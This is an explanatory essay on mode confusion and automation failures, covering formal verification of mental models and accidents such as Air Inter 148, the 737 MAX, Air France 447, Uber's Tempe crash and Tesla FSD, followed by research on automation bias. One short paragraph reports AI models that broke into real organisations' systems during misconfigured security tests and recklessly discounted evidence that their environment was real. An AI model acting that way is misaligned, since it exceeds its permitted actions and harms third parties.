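Feedback about the automation's mode is often weak. The information is usually somewhere in the cockpit, but pilots may have to piece it together from several displays and pages while they are busy with the approach. Sarter and Woods add that weak feedback makes it harder to learn from experience, because pilots who never notice an unexpected mode change have no reason to correct their mental model.

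### Comparing two state machines

*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, 2002) presents a formal way to look for these problems. It describes both the machine and the operator's mental model as state machines, each with a set of states, a set of events, and a rule that gives the next state after each event.

Let *m* be the machine's actual state and *u* the state the operator believes it is in. When an event *e* occurs, the machine's rule *M* and the mental model's rule *U* each give a new state:

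(*m*, *u*) → (*M*(*m*, *e*), *U*(*u*, *e*))

The analyst starts the machine and the operator's mental model in the same state, then follows every possible sequence of events. The operator does not have to know every internal detail of the machine, only the differences that matter for the task. If some sequence makes the machine and the mental model differ in a way that matters for the task, the operator can end up with a wrong belief even after following the mental model correctly.

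An imaginary descent selector has two modes. The number the pilot enters is a rate of descent in speed mode and the slope of the flight path in angle mode. One button switches between the modes, but the selector also returns to speed mode whenever the pilot chooses a new runway. The manual does not mention this reset, so the pilot's mental model includes only the button.

| Machine's mode / pilot's belief | After a button press | After an automatic reset |
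|---|---|---|
| Speed / speed | Angle / angle | Speed / speed |
| Angle / angle | Speed / speed | **Speed / angle** |
| **Speed / angle** | **Angle / speed** | **Speed / angle** |
| **Angle / speed** | **Speed / angle** | Speed / speed |

In the pairs in bold, the machine's mode and the pilot's belief about it disagree. Starting from speed mode, one button press and one new runway are enough to cause this. Pressing the button again does not help, because each press switches both the mode and the belief. A reset can restore agreement, but only by luck. If each mode had its own button, the next press would correct the mistake.

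Degani and Heymann also look for options that the machine offers but the operator's mental model lacks, and for options that the operator expects but the machine does not offer. In Sarter and Woods's study, for example, six pilots thought they could leave the approach mode by pressing its button again, which had no effect at that stage.

### Checking every sequence by computer

A real system can have far too many combinations to check by hand. Rushby used model checking, in which software explores every state a system can reach. His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88.

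One captain was climbing to 5,000 feet with altitude capture armed, so the autopilot should have levelled off at that height. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot entered a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and because capture was no longer armed, the aircraft kept climbing. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign of the problem had been that the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small window.

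Rushby gave his imaginary pilot a simple mental model: once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot disarms it. For this to match the autopilot, the following must always hold:

pilot believes capture is on = (capture is armed **or** the autopilot is levelling off)

In 0.24 seconds, the software found a sequence that broke this rule. In that sequence, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft approaches the height, and the pilot then selects a rate of climb.

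Rushby then tried a repair that Leveson and a colleague had proposed after analysing the same problem by hand. The software found a new disagreement, because telling the aircraft to hold its current altitude now disarmed capture. When he removed that effect, a third problem appeared. Pressing the capture button during levelling-off disarmed capture, but the aircraft still levelled off. He then made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the software found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states.

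He also added a forgetful pilot, whose belief could change at random, and a light that showed whether capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, they no longer led to surprises. Such a light has to show the machine's actual state, which the valve light at Three Mile Island did not.

Designers can run this kind of check before anybody uses the system. But the original problem was already known from the simulator study, and Rushby did not know whether his simplified description matched the real autopilot. The flaw he found in the proposed repair is more impressive because it was not in the analysis done by hand. The method also depends on a plausible guess about the operator's mental model, and does not cover distraction or difficulty remembering the right model. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington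 and colleagues, 2023) proposes a hazard analysis that covers human and automated controllers together.

### Air Inter Flight 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people on board. Its pilots used the same knob and window to set either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and a button to switch between them. The window showed only two digits in each mode, so a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

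The difference is large. At a ground speed of 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet each minute. The rate of descent is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle:

14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 14,700 × 0.058 ≈ 850 feet per minute

A descent of 3,300 feet per minute is almost four times as fast. At the same ground speed, its slope is nearly 13 degrees.

The crew had planned to use a different runway and had to change their approach late. While briefing the new approach, the captain mentioned a glide path of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft then descended from 5,000 feet at 3,300 feet per minute with the autopilot on. According to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, it hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, where it would normally have been at 4,300 feet. The crash came about 45 seconds after the descent began and killed 87 people.

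The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) did not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the investigators thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either confused the modes or set the wrong value. They considered a fault in the control unit very improbable. Mode confusion fits the figures well, because the captain had just mentioned 3.3 degrees and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. However, there is no record of which mode the crew thought they had selected.

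The crew also had chances to notice. The name of the active mode appeared near the number, and about 30 seconds into the descent the captain remarked that they needed to watch it. But both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They had skipped several required callouts, and the investigators described a "serious lack of communication" between them. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, and French rules did not require one.

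Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* reproduces the investigation commission's finding that the design of the vertical mode controls could have contributed to the accident. The commission also wrote that the symbols on the main flight display did not give pilots the best chance of detecting confusion between vertical modes. It recommended showing the selected target on that display and making the figures on the control unit unambiguous. Airbus later changed the control unit's window to show "-3300".

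### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Less than an hour later, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver lost its signal and fell back to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, and so could not account for sideways drift from wind and currents.

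The receiver was now estimating the ship's position, but the officers thought its readings were measurements. The receiver had sounded a brief alarm and showed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (solution) in small type. The NTSB found that the officers knew what these abbreviations meant but had not noticed them.

The autopilot also failed to detect that the receiver's positions were no longer valid. Its designers had not programmed it to recognise the signal that indicated this, so it went on treating the positions as satellite fixes. It compared them with its own dead reckoning, but the two agreed because both calculations used the same heading and speed. The officers' hourly checks had a similar weakness. The officers plotted positions from the same receiver and did not compare them with Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system on board.

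The ship was about 17 miles off course after some 34 hours, so the error grew by an average of only half a mile an hour. On the second evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the entrance to the shipping lanes. He saw a radar target at about the right time and place and took it for that buoy, but it was a different one. The second officer did not see the next buoy, but told the master that the ship had passed it. Lookouts later reported lights and then white water that did not fit the planned route. At about 10:25 p.m. on 10 June, the ship ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island. None of the roughly 1,500 people on board was injured.

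The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation, inadequate training, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The officers had reasons to trust the display, but the missing buoy should have prompted them to check the ship's position without relying on the receiver.

### The collision of the *John S. McCain*

The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was approaching Singapore through heavy traffic before dawn on 21 August 2017. One sailor was controlling both the steering and the engines from a touch-screen station on the bridge. The commanding officer saw him struggling and ordered a second sailor at the next station to take over the engines.

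The NTSB's reconstruction shows that the second sailor's station unintentionally received steering control as well. The system was in a backup manual mode, which let one station take over steering without confirmation from the other. The first sailor found that his wheel no longer had any effect and reported a loss of steering, but the steering was working normally and responding to the neighbouring station.

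The first sailor had been holding a little right rudder to keep the ship straight. During the transfer the rudder returned to the centre, and the ship began to turn left. The commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, but the controls for the two propellers were not linked, so the second sailor initially slowed only the left one, which made the ship turn left faster. The crew regained control from a station near the stern, but too late. About three minutes after the report of lost steering, the ship collided with the tanker *Alnic MC*, killing ten sailors.

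The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had a day and a half to find their mistake, but nothing obvious alerted them to it. The *John S. McCain*'s crew knew at once that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell from an unresponsive wheel whether the steering had failed or another station had control of it. They needed the screens to show clearly which station had control.

### Asiana Flight 214 and the autothrottle

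On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, believed the autothrottle would maintain the aircraft's speed, but it had stopped doing so.

The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected "flight level change" to descend faster. But the altitude set for a possible missed approach was above the aircraft, so the automation began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where the pilot put them. From then on, the crew's understanding of what the automation was doing didn't match what it was actually doing. The speed fell well below the target of 137 knots, and the crew started to abandon the landing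 only when the aircraft was less than 100 feet up.

A post on a pilots' forum, *777 THR mode logic*, reproduces the NTSB's findings about the crew. The pilot had a "faulty mental model" of how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together, and of what happened when he overrode the thrust levers. He probably did not announce selecting flight level change because the crew were not following the airline's procedures consistently. The other pilot was probably attending to the flaps and did not notice the new mode. The NTSB called for a simpler design and better training.

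Silva and Hansman (2016), in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, looked for this pattern in other accidents. They use "divergence" to mean that an operator's assumption about a system's state differs from the actual state by enough to affect the outcome. They examined 11 cases of mode confusion and considered which failure in handling information could have led to the wrong assumption. Eight cases involved autothrottles. In the other three, confusion about a different automated system ended with the crew flying into the ground.

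An autothrottle can also act on false information. Code 7700's *The human to engine interface* discusses a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty altimeter on the captain's side gave a height of −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle used this reading even though the first officer was flying with the instruments on the other side, and it cut the engines to idle as if the aircraft were landing. The aircraft was descending from above the normal path, so idling engines did not look wrong.

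Silva and Hansman chose cases that involved mode confusion, so the cases do not show how common it is. The Flight Safety Foundation found that poor interaction between crews and automatic flight systems was a cause in 20 percent of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. That figure includes cases where crews were unfamiliar with the systems as well as cases where they were unaware of the mode. An analysis quoted by MITRE, a US research organisation, found lack of mode awareness in only 6 percent of reports. According to the analysis, the true figure may be higher, because people find it difficult to report something they did not notice.

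### Would better training have been enough?

Poor training contributed to several of these accidents. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the *John S. McCain* accident was the US Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The NTSB listed the backup steering mode only as a contributing factor. Some of the sailors on the bridge normally served on another ship with different steering controls.

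Sarter and Woods's results also show that experience helps. Five of their six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. All six trainees failed to predict what the system would do if they asked for too fast a climb, compared with five of the experienced pilots.

But experience made a major difference to only three of the planned tasks. Pilots rarely abandon a take-off or lose the glideslope, so they can fly for years without finding out that they misunderstand what would happen. Many kept to a few familiar methods and avoided the functions they understood least. One pilot said after the test, "I never knew that I did not know this." Some knew the relevant fact but did not use it at the right moment. Three of the pilots who had forgotten the autothrottle remembered it as soon as the researchers asked.

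Sarter and Woods therefore recommended training that would explain how the whole system works together and continue after pilots began flying the aircraft. They did not test this training, but it might well work better than the step-by-step instructions their pilots had received. Airlines and regulators have not found the problem easy to fix with training. RASG-PA (2022), a group that coordinates aviation safety in the Americas, issued an advisory on mode awareness ten years after an earlier one had recommended training and airline policies on automation.

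Some systems may also be too complicated for training to be reliable. Rushby proposes measuring this complexity by finding the simplest mental model that always matches the machine. If even that model has many states, people will probably have trouble keeping track of it.

The objection is weakest where the operators already understood the modes. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers knew what dead reckoning was. If the Air Inter crew did confuse the modes, more teaching about the difference between an angle and a vertical speed would probably not have helped, because they needed to know which one they had selected. Training can teach people to check the mode, and a month after the Strasbourg crash the Commission of Investigation approved a warning that asked airlines to review their procedures for doing so. But the check still depends on a display that a busy crew can read correctly at a glance.

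## How do systems misread the world and their operators?

The crews of the *Royal Majesty* and the *John S. McCain* missed information that their equipment had registered correctly. In other accidents, the equipment's own information is wrong.

Every automated system contains assumptions about the world, its own performance, and what its operator will do. Most of these assumptions hold nearly all the time, but some, like the one behind Autopilot's torque measure, fail when it matters. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved false assumptions about both the aircraft and its pilots.

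### The Boeing 737 MAX and its single sensor

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high.

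The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version of MCAS worked. The system activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

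The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS acted on only one. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. A repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the left sensor during refurbishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On the Ethiopian flight, the difference reached 59 degrees. Either disagreement would have been reason enough to leave the stabiliser alone, even though comparing the sensors would not have shown which was wrong.

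MCAS pushed the Lion Air plane's nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight, and the crew countered every movement until the final few. After each correction, the software waited five seconds before it could push the nose down again. It did not treat the repeated corrections as evidence that the sensor might be wrong.

#### Why the pilots did not know about MCAS

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a plan to play the system down. According to minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. Airlines wanted existing 737 pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training, so Boeing had a commercial reason to present the two aircraft as nearly the same. Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

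In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to agree to the omission, on the grounds that MCAS would operate only far outside normal flight. This was closer to the truth for an early version, but Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development.

There was a technical argument for leaving it out. If the stabiliser moves when it should not, pilots follow the existing "runaway stabiliser" procedure whatever the cause: they hold the control column firmly, switch off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, and adjust the stabiliser by hand. Another Lion Air crew used this procedure successfully on the same aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor and no knowledge of MCAS. Even that crew countered several movements before they recognised the pattern, and when the captain turned the switches back on, the problem returned. The procedure works only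 if pilots recognise when to use it, and the crew on the next flight never did.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that manufacturers explain any departure from an established design philosophy to existing users. That advice fits the MAX well, because experienced 737 pilots had no reason to suspect that a new system could move the stabiliser while they were flying by hand.

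#### How Boeing expected pilots to react

In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice an unwanted stabiliser movement, correct it at once, and follow the runaway procedure if it continued. It therefore classed the failure as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries less demanding safety requirements for the design. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. According to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

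The simulator tests behind the classification were also easier than the real failure. Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it and watched how pilots responded. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that would trigger MCAS, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turning and felt the nose drop, with nothing else going wrong.

On the accident flights, the false reading also corrupted other instruments. The captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft lifted off, which is the warning for an approaching stall. Alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Each of these warnings had its own checklist or called for its own response. MCAS stayed inactive until the crew retracted the flaps, and by then the pilots were already busy with what looked like an instrument problem. Only one alert, for disagreement between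 the angle-of-attack sensors, would have pointed to the common cause, and it was not working on the Lion Air aircraft, according to Creedy (2019) in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

Indonesia's investigators named nine contributing factors, which also included maintenance failures and the crew's handling of the emergency. They wrote in their final report, quoted by AIN (2019), that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". The error is more serious because other manufacturers were using the same guidelines.

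Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the Ethiopian crash, because Boeing had told airlines about MCAS after the first accident. The crew discussed the cutout switches after the second stabiliser movement and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief electric adjustments, which required somebody to have turned the switches back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again. US investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the crew had managed the aircraft's speed and followed procedures. They may be right about this crew, but three crews faced the same failure and responded in three different ways, none of which matched the safety analysis.

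#### What changed in certification

Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX in March 2019. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates once rather than repeatedly, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can overcome with the control column. The FAA (2022) put MCAS's reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues to resolve, followed by the reset that let MCAS activate repeatedly. The agency let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots.

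These changes repaired one aircraft, but the NTSB was more concerned about the method of assessment. FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots without clearly explaining how to account for several alerts at once. In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations, including reassessing other passenger aircraft and developing "robust tools and methods" for checking such assumptions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

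The disclosure rule directly addresses what happened with MCAS. Testing assumptions about pilots is harder. A test pilot who expects a failure will usually recognise it faster than a crew on a routine flight, and there are too many combinations of failures and alerts to try them all in a simulator.

### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

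The A330's stall warning also depended on the angle of attack. Small vanes measure this angle by lining up with the airflow, and they are unreliable if the air is moving too slowly. Airbus's software therefore ignored them whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots:

stall warning = (angle of attack above the threshold) **and** (measured airspeed at least 60 knots)

The second condition, a measured airspeed of at least 60 knots, prevents false stall warnings, for example when the aircraft is moving slowly on the ground. An airliner in normal flight always moves faster than that. But Flight 447 was falling with its nose up, at such a steep angle to the airflow that the probes measured less than 60 knots even though the aircraft was moving faster. The warning therefore stopped while the wing was deeply stalled.

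The stall warning started again when the pilot lowered the nose. Lowering the nose is how a pilot recovers from a stall, but it also raised the measured airspeed above 60 knots, so the software accepted the vanes' readings again and sounded the warning. Raising the nose, which was the wrong response, could silence it.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, did not regard this as the main cause in its 2012 final report. The warning had earlier sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it, so the crew had failed to recognise the stall before the 60-knot rule had any effect. The BEA's explanations included the pilots' lack of practice with high-altitude stalls, brief earlier warnings that could have seemed false, and the absence of anything on the displays to confirm what the sound meant. It also said the flight director, a guide on the display that shows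 pilots where to point the nose, may have encouraged them to keep it up.

The investigators nevertheless recommended that Europe's regulator review how stall warnings behave at very low measured speeds. The timing of the captain's return suggests why. He had been resting, and came back into the cockpit a few seconds before the 54-second warning ended. He had not seen the emergency begin and was best placed to take a fresh look at it, but the clearest evidence of a stall disappeared almost as soon as he arrived. A continuous warning might not have saved the aircraft, which was soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, but it would have given consistent information to him and to a pilot who briefly tried lowering the nose.

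### Uber's test car in Tempe

The 737 MAX and the A330 received bad measurements. Uber's automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, had working sensors and detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but its software failed to predict her path.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car had approached at about 44 mph with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software labelled the woman and what it predicted she would do.

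| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
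| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a goal the software assigned based on the object's label. For example, it normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

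Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and started its calculation again. When it labelled the woman a bicycle, it treated her as a new object, even though the sensors had been following her for three seconds. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane.

The system never labeled the person a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing from observed movement, but only if it had already identified the person as a pedestrian and kept that classification.

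Mislabelling can kill even when the label stays the same, as when Patriot missile batteries classified friendly aircraft as missiles. In the Tempe crash, the software changed its label so often that the changes were evidence that its perception was unreliable. It did not respond to these changes by slowing the car or alerting the operator.

#### The one-second delay

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that the bicycle would be fully in the car's path, so the plan no longer worked. This was now an emergency under Uber's rules, meaning a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking.

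The car then did nothing about the hazard for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software would check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator would take over. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake to its maximum only if that could prevent the collision altogether. A rough calculation shows why it did not qualify even at the start. The car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking at the maximum of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed

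19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

to stop, without counting the time it takes for brakes to build up force. For a collision that it could not prevent, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually. It did so 0.2 seconds before impact. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make the collision less severe, although a pedestrian's chance of survival depends heavily on the speed at which a car hits her.

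The calculation also leaves out that she was walking, so a car that slowed down without stopping would have given her more time to get out of its way. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but they show how much difference even late braking could make.

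#### The operator in Uber's design

Uber's design relied on the operator to prevent a collision in an emergency. Uber instructed operators to watch the road and keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before impact, just before the car first detected the pedestrian, and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph.

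The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. It also said that long periods of visual distraction are a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes with supervising a system that usually works. It listed Uber's failure to adequately recognise this risk and control it effectively among the contributing factors.

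The Uber operator's inattention was clearly dangerous, and her job was to watch the road. But Uber's emergency rule depended on her noticing the hazard within about a second, without an alert, after many uneventful trips. Boeing, by contrast, had expected its pilots to have a visual cue, the movement of the trim wheel.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

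### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

A system that could detect when its view of the road was unreliable could warn the driver before it made a serious mistake. Tesla has tried to build this ability into Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways but still requires the driver to supervise. FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance in mid-2021, and added software meant to detect when conditions had degraded the cameras' view.

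NHTSA is investigating whether this software works. It opened a preliminary inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related. The fatal crash killed a pedestrian in November 2023, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

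In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records show further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, it had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The company concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing the cameras' raw signal had eliminated the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the evidence.

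A driver can usually see fog or low sun, but a warning from the car is still useful because the driver cannot see how well the cameras are working. Cameras and human eyes do not fail at the same moment, and a car that keeps driving smoothly gives the impression that its cameras are still working. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

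The letter also asks about Tesla's public statements. It lists 15 examples of the company's publicity, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk. When someone said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website states, in smaller print, that FSD needs active supervision. A driver who had read both could reasonably be unsure how FSD would perform in fog.

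In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why, and what research Tesla did on whether drivers would still notice the alert. The agency has also asked about changes Tesla made to stop cars slowing down for nonexistent visibility problems. Designers face the same trade-off here as Uber did with its one-second delay and Airbus with its 60-knot rule. Frequent false alarms annoy people and teach them to ignore warnings, but any measure that suppresses false alarms may also suppress real warnings.

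The evidence so far justifies an investigation but does not settle it. Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles do not give a crash rate, and NHTSA has not compared FSD with human drivers in fog. But the agency thinks the count may be too low, because limits in Tesla's data made it hard to identify every crash in which FSD was active. A Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, but that crash cannot yet be added to the evidence. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

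Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes and the alerts. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

### Anthropic's misconfigured security tests

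Sometimes operators give a system false information about its situation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Because the testers and models began with the same false belief, the error resembles the one about the chemicals at Shell Moerdijk more than a disagreement between person and machine. The models came across evidence that their environment was real, but Anthropic judged that they had discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly.

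## Why do trained people follow wrong advice?

Boeing, Uber and Tesla all counted on a person to correct the machine when it went wrong. Trained people often do, but they also miss problems that an aid has not flagged and accept advice that contradicts evidence in front of them. The same wrong decision can have several causes. The person may not check, or may check with the machine's answer already in mind. They may also have lost track of the situation, or lost the skill needed to see that something is wrong.

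### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing mainly about industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why supervising a machine is so difficult. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These usually include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly.

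Monitoring requires steady attention to something that rarely changes. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep this up effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking in what they are.

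The operator may also be unable to check the computer's decisions. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are correct. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

Taking over from an automated system is harder still, because something has usually gone wrong by then and the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But automation removes the everyday practice that maintains this skill, and the more reliable the system is, the less practice the operator gets. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

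Her paper is an argument based on other people's research and reports no new experiment. It describes the position of Uber's test operator very well, but it fits a radiologist less well. A radiologist with an AI adviser still looks at every image, so boredom can't fully explain why radiologists follow wrong suggestions.

### Checking less when the system is usually right

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on omission and commission errors in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the method in detail. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone.

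Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a correct instrument was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six.

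The students with the aid got more events right overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argued that the results should cause alarm about modern cockpits. The aided students did much better on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, which more than made up for their extra errors on the other 12. The experiment therefore shows that an aid can create new errors while reducing the total. It provides little evidence about professionals, since the students had practised for only ten minutes.

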